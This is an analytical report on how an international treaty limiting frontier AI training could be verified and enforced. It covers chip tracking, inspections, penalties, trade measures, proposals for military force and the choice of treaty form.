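Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify many of these owners, but that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for.

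Satellites can find large sites because their cooling equipment is easy to see. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and typically has cooling towers far bigger than an ordinary building of its size would need. In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all those below, though the sample included only four of the smaller ones. Smaller sites are harder to find because a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

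Electricity records cannot show that a building contains AI chips, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily day and night, as large data centres do. Inspectors can still use the records to decide which buildings to ask about.

These figures assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think hiding a site near the upper end would be difficult. At the rate used in earlier examples, 10,000 chips reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days but take more than nine months to reach 10²⁶. Satellites are therefore much more useful for enforcing a high limit than a low one.

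### Checking what the chips compute

Suppose a declared site has 10,000 chips. In a 30-day month they can provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can match 6.9 million of these to permitted work, 300,000 are left over, enough for

300,000 × 3,600 × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

That is under half of a 10²⁴ limit, but the same gap every month would add up to more than the limit in about ten weeks. Inspectors therefore have to keep a running total for each site. They also need measurements accurate to within a few percent.

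Some of these measurements come from equipment outside the chips, such as sensors that record how much power the chips draw and network taps that sample the data passing between them. Inspectors can then repeat randomly chosen parts of a declared training run on computers they trust and check whether they get nearly the same result. Harack and colleagues would have the operator hand over, at the time of the run, a short code calculated from its data. If the operator later showed the inspectors different data, the code would not match. The repeat run would take place in a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded together, so that neither could steal the model.

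Work on such equipment has reached early experiments. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) described measurements of the current an Nvidia H200 chip drew while running training, inference (the use of a finished model) and non-AI work. Some recordings included training hidden inside a declared service for users, which inspectors would need to recognise. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a cluster's traffic without a processor that both sides have to trust. Inspectors would still have to check whether the recorded traffic matched the declaration and followed the rules.

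A cruder method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large updates, while a model answering users sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. These chips could still serve users but could not efficiently join a larger training run, and by themselves they would need more than seven months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The method requires only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors don't have to see any code. It would stop working if developers learned to train well over slow connections.

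The most exact records would come from the chips. Many recent AI chips offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither can see and get a signed result. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried it with Anthropic in a pilot of confidential safety tests. But this technology was not designed to resist a government that physically possesses the chip. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such security features. If existing chips are not secure enough, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

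Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They think equipment outside the chips might take only several months to design, build and install. That may be realistic for a simple sensor, but Baker and colleagues point out that precise checks could require making and installing millions of devices, one for every chip. Baker and colleagues also expect that states will be able to get around both kinds of technical check until much more research is done.

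These estimates count from when the work is funded. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that secure location reports were at least two years away. Those two years have passed, but in April *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still found a substantial gap between commercial chip security and what a treaty would need. Funding has been small. Baker and colleagues mention grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one leading family of devices.

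### Asking the people involved

A secret project needs people, and any of them might talk. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be

1 − 0.99²⁸⁷ ≈ 94 percent.

With a team of 20, it would be only 18 percent. A government could choose a small, loyal team, and small teams would become more practical if AI did more of the research. Fear also affects everyone at once, so the individual chances are not really independent.

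The draft on If Anyone Builds It tries to reduce that fear. It would cancel secrecy agreements that prevent people from reporting violations, forbid retaliation against whistleblowers and their families, and oblige states to offer them asylum. The nuclear treaties have no comparable protection. A government that is already breaking the convention may ignore these rules too, so whistleblowers can rely more on asylum abroad than on legal protection at home.

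Interviews with staff can reveal a violation even if no one intends to disclose it, because invented accounts may contradict each other. But staff also know trade secrets, so Baker and colleagues would limit inspectors to a narrow set of questions agreed in advance. The agency could begin interviews and a whistleblower programme long before the technical equipment was ready.

### Combining several checks

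Because no method is reliable enough alone, most proposals use several. Suppose a chip register, a satellite search and a whistleblower programme each have a 50 percent chance of detecting a certain violation. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one detects it is

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 percent.

If they all fail in the same cases, the chance stays at 50 percent, and the second and third checks add nothing. Real systems fall somewhere in between. Suppose that in 30 percent of cases the cheating is so well organised that all three checks fail. For each check still to succeed half the time overall, it must succeed in about 71 percent of the other cases. Together the three then detect

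0.7 × (1 − 0.29³) ≈ 68 percent.

An agency should therefore choose methods that fail for different reasons. Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The last three are less independent than this description implies, because a small team that keeps its secrets could defeat most of them at once. Satellite images don't depend on anyone's loyalty, so they add more to a whistleblower programme than interviews do.

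More checks also mean more false alarms. If three independent checks each wrongly flag 5 percent of honest sites, about 14 percent of honest sites will be flagged at least once. With 200 honest sites, that is nearly 30 wrongly flagged in every round. The agency should ask for an explanation and then inspect more closely before other states decide how to respond.

### Inspections in the draft treaties

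The version on If Anyone Builds It would create an International Superintelligence Agency, with separate divisions to track chips, check their use, oversee research and collect intelligence from governments. The agency would monitor chip factories and follow each new AI chip until it was installed in a declared site. Production would stop at any factory the agency could not monitor. At declared sites, states would accept continuous checks by inspectors, cameras and sensors. If these checks could not show that the chips were doing only permitted work, the operator would have to switch them off. This rule puts the burden of proof on the operator and allows an agreement to begin before better ways of checking exist, but honest owners could lose the use of chips that were doing only permitted work.

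The draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected secret sites. A request from a state party can prompt one, and so can the agency's own intelligence analysis. The second route might avoid the problem with the Chemical Weapons Convention, where each state waits for another to make the accusation. The accused state must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch it and search people and vehicles that leave. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year, enough to follow up good leads but far too few to search thousands of ordinary buildings.

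The AI draft's rule for approving inspections is weaker than the Chemical Weapons Convention's, under which an inspection goes ahead unless 31 of 41 council members vote to stop it. Under the AI draft, a majority of a fifteen-member council must vote in favour, so a powerful state could escape inspection by persuading eight members to vote no or abstain. The accusing and accused states must also both approve the inspectors. The draft calls for lists of approved inspectors, but these would help only if a state could not withdraw its approval after an accusation. Drafters should adopt the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that inspections proceed by default.

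The version by Scher and colleagues relies more on the United States and China monitoring each other, with a technical body to coordinate the work. This is realistic, since both countries have the ability and the incentive to do so. Smaller states would have to trust what they were told. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third country could count on American and Chinese intelligence agencies to catch violations by the rival power. That works as long as the two remain rivals and do not agree to overlook each other's violations.

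### Whether AI can be verified at all

The Russian diplomat-scholar who called verification of a comprehensive ban practically impossible had good reasons for doubt. Software is easy to copy, AI chips are already widespread, and armed forces will not want foreigners near their computers. Even supporters such as Harack and colleagues expect five years of work to allow only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons. A Lawfare commentary based on a report about international verification places AI among the harder cases but still considers verification possible.

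Supporters reply that very few companies can make the chips. Besides the Dutch and Taiwanese monopolies described earlier, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the fast memory that AI chips need. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think no state could build one in secret today, so inspectors could follow nearly every new chip from the factory. This is a strong answer for future chips, but inspectors would still have to find the million or so existing ones that may remain unaccounted for. Just 1 percent of those could break a 10²⁴ limit in three days.

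AI chips last a few years, so a hidden stock shrinks if its owner can't replace them, but better algorithms make each remaining chip more useful. If half of a hidden stock fails within two years while algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the surviving chips can do 0.5 × 3² = 4.5 times as much as the whole stock could at the start. The restrictions on research that Scher and colleagues propose would help, but research is much harder to inspect than a factory.

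Sceptics are right that inspectors could not reliably enforce a strict ban with a low compute limit today. But they are too pessimistic about an agreement on the largest training runs, which involve big sites, many people and a traceable supply of chips. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 made a similar distinction, banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, where they were hard to detect.

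## Penalties for breaking the rules

A convention should treat violations by companies differently from violations by governments. Suppose Arvenia's developer trains a model above its licensed limit. If the national body discovers the run, stops it and fines the company, Arvenia has kept its promise to other states. If the national body knowingly ignored the run, or the government ordered it, Arvenia itself has broken the convention.

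The drafts could make this distinction clearer. Scher and colleagues would require each state to prevent banned research by anyone in its jurisdiction. Read strictly, one company that evaded detection could put an honest government in breach, giving that government a reason to hide the violation once it found it. It would be better to hold a state responsible for failing to look for violations or to act on them.

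### Penalties on companies

Penalties for companies have to come from national law. Trager and colleagues leave them to the company's home state, even where the agency's staff monitor the company. Scher and colleagues would require each state to pass laws with penalties severe enough to deter banned research. They cite as a precedent the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which punished unauthorised disclosures with fines and imprisonment.

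A penalty deters a company or state that weighs costs against benefits if

probability of detection × loss > gain.

If a violation has a 50 percent chance of being detected, the loss from being caught must be more than twice the gain to deter it. A company that expects to gain $2 billion from an unlicensed training run would have to lose more than $4 billion if caught. Fines alone may not reach that level. The EU's AI Act generally caps fines on large developers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the cap is $1.5 billion, which would be too low to deter the violation even if detection were certain. Suspending the company's licence for a month would cost it about $4.2 billion in sales.

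The condition assumes that the company keeps its gain after being caught. If the national body makes it delete the model, the company gains only if it isn't caught, and with a 50 percent chance of detection, a loss of just over $2 billion is enough to deter it. In this example, requiring deletion therefore deters as much as doubling the fine. Shareholders bear most of a fine, so the law should also let courts punish executives who knowingly approve a forbidden run.

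### From a finding to the Security Council

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a government that suspects another of cheating notifies that government and the agency's leaders. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the Executive Council can investigate. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action.

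Miotti's draft has no such series of steps. Under it, states would report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council and settle disputes about the treaty by negotiation. Trager and colleagues want to avoid relying on the Security Council because referrals are highly politicised and AI needs a faster response. The main penalty they propose is the loss of a certificate and the trade that depends on it. A convention could combine these ideas as follows.

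| Step | Who decides | What happens to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary finding | The agency's auditors or inspectors | It receives the evidence in writing |
| Consultation | The agency's permanent staff lead it | It explains itself within days |
| Deadline | The agency's permanent staff | It must correct the fault by a fixed date |
| Loss of certificate | The agency, with an appeal to its tribunal | It loses certified status, for new models first |
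| Loss of benefits | The council for the agency's help; each member for its own chips and models | It loses access to shared technology |
| Trade measures | Each member, under its own law | It loses export markets and supplies |
| Referral | The agency's council refers the case; the Security Council decides what to do | It may face binding UN sanctions |

A late report should draw the first penalty in the table, and usually nothing further. A state that hides a data centre should lose its certificate immediately. In either case, the agency should be able to order disputed chips switched off during the consultation. At the rate used in earlier examples, 100,000 chips pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, so a violation could be complete before a five-day wait for an explanation is over.

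Penalties under the Chemical Weapons Convention can take years to impose. In April 2020 investigators concluded that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons three years earlier. In July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the sites involved. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the members suspended its right to vote and hold office in the organisation. The loss mattered little to a government fighting a civil war. Russia, Syria's ally, could veto stronger penalties in the UN Security Council, where Britain, China, France and the United States also have a veto. If an AI convention relied on the Security Council for binding penalties, the states most likely to lead in AI could therefore block any against themselves.

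### Refusing trade with uncertified states

Under the Trager proposal, each member would use its own customs and export laws to refuse goods made with AI from an uncertified state, and perhaps to withhold chips from that state. No international body would have to vote for sanctions.

Ordinary sanctions tend to be weak because every government would like the others to bear the cost. The stricter version of the proposal addresses this by making a state's own certificate depend on enforcing the trade rule. A government that wanted to keep trading with a violator would have to persuade the others to change the rules. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a member with a very large market left, the others might have to choose between trading with it and keeping their certificates, and the scheme could collapse if enough of them chose trade.

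Aviation and shipping already work similarly. Ports can turn away or detain ships from countries that fall short of international standards. Trager and colleagues also cite research by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who found that most treaties had not produced their intended effects, but that treaties enforced through trade or finance were more likely to succeed.

AI is harder to stop at a border than a ship. A car carries no trace of the model that helped design its brakes. Suppose a product has 200 suppliers and each has a 1 percent chance of having used uncertified AI. The chance that none of them has is

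0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13 percent.

A strict rule would thus block most complicated goods, and customs officers could not tell which goods to block. Trager and colleagues point to the forestry method, in which every company that handles certified wood keeps records, and to techniques for marking digital files. Both methods help when sellers are honest. Trager and colleagues also accept that software is harder to control than physical products and that export controls would have to change.

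The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals faced almost the same problem. Its members considered banning goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with solvents, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. An AI convention should begin with what officials can identify, namely the models themselves, online access to them, and products that contain or call on a model.

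World trade law is a smaller obstacle, if members write the rule carefully. World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements let states restrict trade where necessary to protect life or health, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a pretext for protectionism. Trager and colleagues expect a WTO panel to weigh the importance of the aim, how much the rule contributes to it, how much trade it restricts, and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. Preventing a catastrophe is clearly important enough. Refusing a frontier model from a state without a regulator would probably pass the other tests too, but refusing shoes because their designer used an uncertified chatbot probably would not. An international standard would strengthen the members' case, because WTO rules favour national requirements based on one.

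The closest precedent is a WTO dispute over shrimp. The United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's appeals body accepted the ban's aim but ruled against the way the United States applied it. American officials had demanded essentially the same methods everywhere, given some countries more time than others, and offered no proper hearing. The United States then made the rule more flexible and tried to negotiate, and the appeals body accepted the revised ban in 2001. An AI agency that audited every state by the same procedure and heard appeals would avoid most of those faults.

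Members could also rely on the WTO's exception for essential security interests, but a panel ruled in 2019 that governments are not entirely free to decide when it applies. The law is also less certain for AI than for shrimp. Trager and colleagues note that lawyers still debate whether trade law covers AI, and whether its exceptions apply to the way a product is made. The WTO's appeals body also has no judges, so if a state loses a case and appeals, the appeal can't be heard.

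The trade rule is weakest against a state that makes its own chips. Suppose such a state imports 60 percent of its computing power and makes the rest. If members stop selling to it and it can run only its own chips, a four-month training run takes ten months. In practice the delay would be shorter at first, because imported chips keep working after sales stop. Members could do more damage by withholding the machines and spare parts that its chip factories need, since few companies make them, but the full effect would take years. A large home market would also soften the state's loss of exports. If the violator were the United States, home of the leading chip designers, members would be threatening one of their own main suppliers.

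### Ozone, money laundering and North Korea

The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging precedent. Adopted in 1987, it required members to stop importing the main ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting to them in 1993. A non-member could keep trading if it showed that it met the same limits. Every UN member eventually joined, and the world has phased out almost 99 percent of the controlled chemicals.

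Trade limits deserve only part of the credit. Companies also found substitutes, and a fund created in 1990 paid many of the costs of poorer countries. When Russia said in 1995 that it could not meet its deadline, the members restricted its exports of the chemicals while foreign donors paid to close its factories, which stopped production in 2000. An AI convention would have a harder task because a state that gives up a frontier model may have no equal substitute, whereas a refrigerator works about as well with another coolant.

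The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) publishes lists that have no legal force but are effective because banks become more cautious about dealing with the countries on them. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being on the milder "grey" list reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. FATF put Pakistan on the grey list in 2018 and removed it in 2022, after the country completed 34 required actions.

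Iran and North Korea, however, have spent more than a decade on the stricter "black" list without satisfying FATF. They already had few links to foreign banks, so they had less to lose. FATF has also been cautious with a powerful country. In 2023 it suspended Russia's membership over the invasion of Ukraine but did not put the country on either list. Listing therefore works best on a state that depends on foreign business and can satisfy the auditors without giving up something it considers vital.

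North Korea considered its bomb vital. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. When its accounts of plutonium did not match inspectors' measurements, the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites in February 1993. North Korea refused and announced that it would withdraw from the treaty, then suspended the withdrawal. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium reactors in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

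The Security Council imposed its first sanctions for the nuclear programme within days of that test, more than thirteen years after the IAEA had asked to see the sites. North Korea has tested five more bombs since. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), the UN still does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but this has made no practical difference to the weapons. The 1994 deal did freeze the plutonium programme for eight years. The inspectors also did their job, noticing the discrepancy long before the country had a bomb to test, but other governments then failed to agree on a response strong enough to change North Korea's mind.

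### When the prize is a decisive lead

For a state, the chance of punishment depends on politics as well as detection. If inspectors have a 50 percent chance of catching a violation and other governments have a 40 percent chance of then acting on it, the chance of punishment is 20 percent. To deter the violation, the loss from punishment must then be more than five times the gain from it. A broad trade ban might still be enough to deter a state seeking an ordinary commercial advantage.

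Sanctions would not deter a government that believed the first superintelligence would give it a decisive lead over every rival. Suppose it valued that lead at $50 trillion. Even with a 50 percent chance of punishment, the loss would have to exceed $100 trillion, which is close to the world's annual output and more than any sanctions could impose. A state that succeeded might also be strong enough to ignore sanctions or force others to lift them, which would reduce the loss it expected.

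People who want a ban dispute how much a government would gain by cheating. Scher and colleagues call the race to superintelligence "lose-lose" because they expect a system that nobody can control to kill its builders too. A government that shared this view would have no reason to cheat, but the convention also has to restrain governments that think they could control superintelligence.

Making a forbidden project slow and easy to interrupt is therefore more important than punishing it afterwards. Scher and colleagues use the term breakout time for the period between a group's decision to build superintelligence and its success. Other states must be able to detect the project, agree on a response and stop the work within that period. A state with 100,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, before most trade measures had any effect, while a state with 1,000 chips would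 need almost eight years.

Destroying the world's AI chips and closing the factories could extend breakout time to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this because they think states can monitor chips well enough to keep using them. They mention several milder precautions that their draft leaves out:

- The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's large chip clusters.
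- New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep running.
- States could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize the equipment if its owner left the agreement.

Miotti's draft would make each state test its ability to stop a training run before or immediately after it crosses the limit.

These precautions act faster than sanctions, but they could cause new disasters. A hacker who gained control of the switches could disable the computers that hospitals and banks rely on, and a hostile government could threaten to do the same. Finke assumes that states will not have such controls, so he expects great powers to face little material pressure and to comply mainly to protect their reputations.

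*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states prevent violations by using AI agents designed to refuse instructions that would breach a chosen treaty. This could stop an official from using an agent to help with a forbidden project. A government that wanted to cheat could still use an agent without the restriction, so inspectors would have to check which agents it ran.

### Force in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

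The institute's draft goes further than any of this by letting any member take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence or is about to try. Members could sabotage a project by hacking it, seize its chips, or destroy its hardware in a military attack. The target could be a country that never joined. A country that wants to leave the agreement would first have to remove or disable its large chip clusters, and could still be a target afterwards.

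The draft allows force only if it is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, states must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. An attacker must try to spare civilians, explain publicly what it is targeting and what would end the operation, and stop once the threat is gone. It may not annex territory or use the operation to change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate. But a single state can decide to attack, and the Executive Council reviews its decision only afterwards. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council starts with only the United States and China, so if one attacked the other, those same two states would review the attack.

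The legal objections are serious. The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself "if an armed attack occurs". The draft relies on self-defence, on the grounds that the speed and scale of the threat may require states to act first. Many lawyers accept a right to use force to prevent an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is not an armed attack, and the feared harm might never occur. The Charter also prevails over other treaties, so members could not create a new right to attack by agreeing on one, especially against a country that had not signed.

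The annotations on If Anyone Builds It cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges and the 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as precedents. These show that governments sometimes use force against weapons programmes, but they don't show that the law permits it. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor.

Escalation is the greater practical danger. The state under attack may have nuclear weapons, and it may break its promise not to retaliate once missiles hit its territory. The evidence of a violation may also be wrong. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly because of weapons programmes that no longer existed. A data centre that trains a banned model can look the same from above as one that serves ordinary customers.

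Scher and colleagues reply that states will act against a mortal threat whether or not a treaty allows it, so it is safer to write down the conditions and limits in advance. The short deadlines for consultation are meant to give governments a ruling before they feel compelled to attack. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a forecast by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that, even without a treaty, great powers would hack or bomb a rival's AI facilities to keep it from reaching superintelligence first.

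Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, defends the threat of force in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He compares it to the force behind domestic law, which people can predict and therefore avoid. He argues that vague warnings help start wars, and cites Hitler, who read Britain's diplomatic language about Poland as conciliatory. If North Korea built an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips, Yudkowsky would have diplomats tell it plainly to shut the site down or see it destroyed with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, which would end badly for it, and he would accept the risk to preserve an agreement that protected everyone.

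He is right that a clear threat is less likely to cause a war by accident. But in his example the United States and China stand together against a much weaker country. If one of them were the violator, the other would have to threaten a nuclear power of similar strength, and both would know how much the country making the threat wanted to avoid carrying it out. Force might help the two countries impose an agreement on others, but it is a poor way to hold either of them to it, so early detection and limits on chips matter most for these two leading states.

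### Benefits that members can lose

A state that benefits from the convention has something to lose by breaking it. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The version on If Anyone Builds It goes further, allowing only members to carry out supervised AI activities or own chips that could be dangerous without supervision. Trager and colleagues propose that their organisation, or a separate one, share safe AI technology widely and help states build up their regulators. Miotti's draft includes a promise to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally, but leaves the methods to later cooperation.

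The form of a benefit determines whether members can withdraw it. Chips shipped to a country keep working after it breaks the rules, but members can end its access to chips in a data centre elsewhere the same day. Similarly, they can cut off access to a model that runs on its developer's servers, but not to one whose weights the country has downloaded. Poorer states may reasonably object that relying on remote access leaves them dependent on foreign suppliers. The agency could reassure them by guaranteeing access for as long as they kept their certificates, so that a supplier could not cut them off over an unrelated dispute.

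Technical help for the national body should continue even during a suspension, because withdrawing advisers would not help a state with too few examiners correct its faults. Individual researchers may also need help, because a ban on some kinds of AI research would put skilled people out of work, and a government planning a secret project would want to hire them. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists employed in peaceful research.

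## Drafting the convention so that it can start and be updated

The convention's penalties bind no state until it is in force, and one badly chosen clause can delay that for decades. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has 179 ratifications but is still not in force after thirty years, because it requires 44 named states to ratify it first. The choice of legal form also determines how much states must agree on before anything starts.

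### Four forms of agreement

A single detailed treaty puts every duty in one text, so each government knows what it is accepting. The Chemical Weapons Convention took this form. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, find that such treaties on weapons of mass destruction tend to have more specific duties and stronger enforcement than framework conventions. But negotiators spent about twelve years on the chemical weapons text. A hurried AI treaty could be worse than a slow one, because treaties are very hard to amend and any mistakes might last for decades.

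A framework convention leaves most of the detail to protocols, which states negotiate through a regular conference of the parties.

A few states can also make a treaty and invite others to join. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks, after years of failed talks on a complete ban. More than a hundred other states later joined. But states invited later can resent rules they had no part in writing. Villalobos and Maas give the example of the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime, which Brazil did not join until 2022 and India had not joined at the time of their paper, partly because neither had taken part in the negotiations.

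The quickest option is a non-binding compact, which no parliament has to ratify. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, who expect declarations and shared norms to come first and perhaps prepare the way for treaties. Rules on reporting nuclear accidents developed this way. In 1985 the IAEA issued voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents that could affect other countries. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, negotiators drew on them to write a binding convention, which was in force by the end of October. The guidelines saved time once governments wanted a treaty, but they had not made the Soviet Union report the accident promptly.

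### The record of framework conventions

Protocols have often entered into force long after their parent conventions. The UN's climate convention entered into force in 1994, the Kyoto Protocol 11 years later, and the Paris Agreement 22 years later. Villalobos and Maas found similar gaps of 10 and 21 years for two protocols to the biodiversity convention. The Montreal Protocol on ozone, however, followed its parent convention by only four months.

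Villalobos and Maas cite the lawyer Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states choose a framework because they are already deadlocked, so the protocols will be difficult to agree on too. If this is right, the delays have more to do with the subject than with the legal form. A few companies make most frontier AI, as with ozone-depleting chemicals, but what states would have to give up is more like what they would have to give up to limit climate change.

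States can also join the framework and stay out of the protocols. The United States ratified the climate convention in 1992 but never ratified its Kyoto Protocol. A country could likewise join an AI safety convention and attend every conference while accepting no limits on its developers. Villalobos and Maas warn that such a convention could create an illusion of regulation and crowd out better solutions.

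They still favour a framework, mainly because without one there may be two rival treaties. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety without restricting their own companies much, while China and a group of developing countries might agree to share AI's benefits and adopt stricter controls. A framework could cover model safety and the sharing of benefits in general terms and keep both groups in the same negotiations.

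To avoid the usual delays, Villalobos and Maas recommend a hybrid convention that contains detailed duties wherever states already agree. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste did this for shipments and left liability to a protocol. The AI convention would also list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and include at least a basic verification system that the conference could extend without a new protocol.

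A duty to negotiate is weak by itself. The nuclear powers, for example, promised to pursue disarmament but have not kept that promise. An AI convention should therefore contain a default rule for each protocol, such as a provisional compute limit, that takes effect if the parties miss the deadline. Agreeing on the detailed duties may also be harder than Villalobos and Maas hoped, because they suggest prohibiting highly advanced systems that can plan over longer periods, and companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks.

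### The Council of Europe's convention

The only binding treaty on AI so far, published by the Council of Europe (2024), is a framework convention. It requires each party to take measures to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. People must be able to complain about decisions that significantly affect their rights, and to get enough information to contest them. Each party must also take measures to identify and reduce risks, and consider whether to ban particular uses.

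The convention has broad exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention may therefore not apply when a company trains a frontier model or an army uses one.

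The label "AI safety treaty" in Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety treaty* is misleading, because the convention does not certify that any system is safe. It sets no compute limit or pass mark. It calls for testing before first use only "where appropriate", and each party decides when that is. The conference of the parties discusses national reports and makes recommendations, but it cannot examine a model or stop its release. Villalobos and Maas add that most of the duties repeat existing international law.

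The Council of Europe's AI convention enters into force three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three of the Council's member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories as of 23 October 2026, among them the United States, Britain and Japan, but only the European Union had ratified. Work on the treaty began in 2019, according to the Council of Europe, so even if the four missing ratifications came at once, it would have taken about eight years to enter into force.

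States could add a safety protocol to this convention, since its preamble allows for further instruments, but a separate convention is more practical. A protocol would have to reverse the convention's exemptions for research and defence. China has also not signed, and Villalobos and Maas point out that the existing parties would have to consent unanimously before an outside state could join.

### A framework with a safety protocol

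Cass-Beggs and colleagues have designed such a convention, with nine possible protocols on subjects that include access to AI, military use and concentrations of power. They would begin with a protocol on catastrophic risk, because the harm could be extreme and might be only a few years away, and because every country has an interest in preventing it. The protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers:

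- If the risk to global public safety is negligible, no common rules apply.
- If it is manageable, the developers and users need a licence that meets common standards.
- If it is tolerable but higher, only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system.
- If it is unacceptable, nobody may develop the system until better safety methods exist.

Models can move between tiers without a change to the treaty. If AI advances slowly and control methods improve, national regulators could handle almost everything and the laboratory would have little to do. If capabilities advance quickly and no one finds a reliable method of control, many of the most advanced models would be confined to the laboratory, and even the laboratory would not train the most powerful models it could.

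But this flexibility means that a government ratifying the protocol cannot know whether its leading company will need a licence next year or have to stop work, because a political council sets the boundaries between the tiers. Some governments will not accept that uncertainty. The drafters could reassure them by putting the first boundaries in an annex, so that everyone knows which rules apply on the first day.

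Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest leaving most new institutions to the protocols so that states can agree on the framework quickly. Huang, in Völkerrechtsblog, also wants duties to expand as consensus grows. Villalobos and Maas, by contrast, want verification to begin immediately. Drafters can satisfy both aims by opening the framework and the safety protocol for signature on the same day and making acceptance of the protocol a condition of membership. The 1980 convention on inhumane weapons similarly required a state to accept at least two protocols to join.

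### How many states must ratify first

Suppose a convention names the states that must ratify before it enters into force, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of doing so in time. The chance that all of them do is

five named states: 0.8⁵ ≈ 33 percent;
ten named states: 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11 percent.

If any eight of the ten were enough, the chance would rise to 68 percent. A long list of required states can keep a treaty from entering into force even when each state is very likely to ratify. With 44 named states, a 98 percent chance for each gives only a 41 percent chance that all of them ratify.

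The test ban treaty has such a list. Its drafters wanted to include every state that might be able to build a bomb, so they named 44 that had taken part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors, according to the CTBTO (2025), the body that prepares for the treaty's operation. Nine of the 44 ratifications are still missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel, which have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have done neither. Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023.

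Decisions to ratify are not independent, although the calculation assumes they are. Two rivals may each wait for the other to go first, which makes a long list even riskier. One ratification may also prompt several more.

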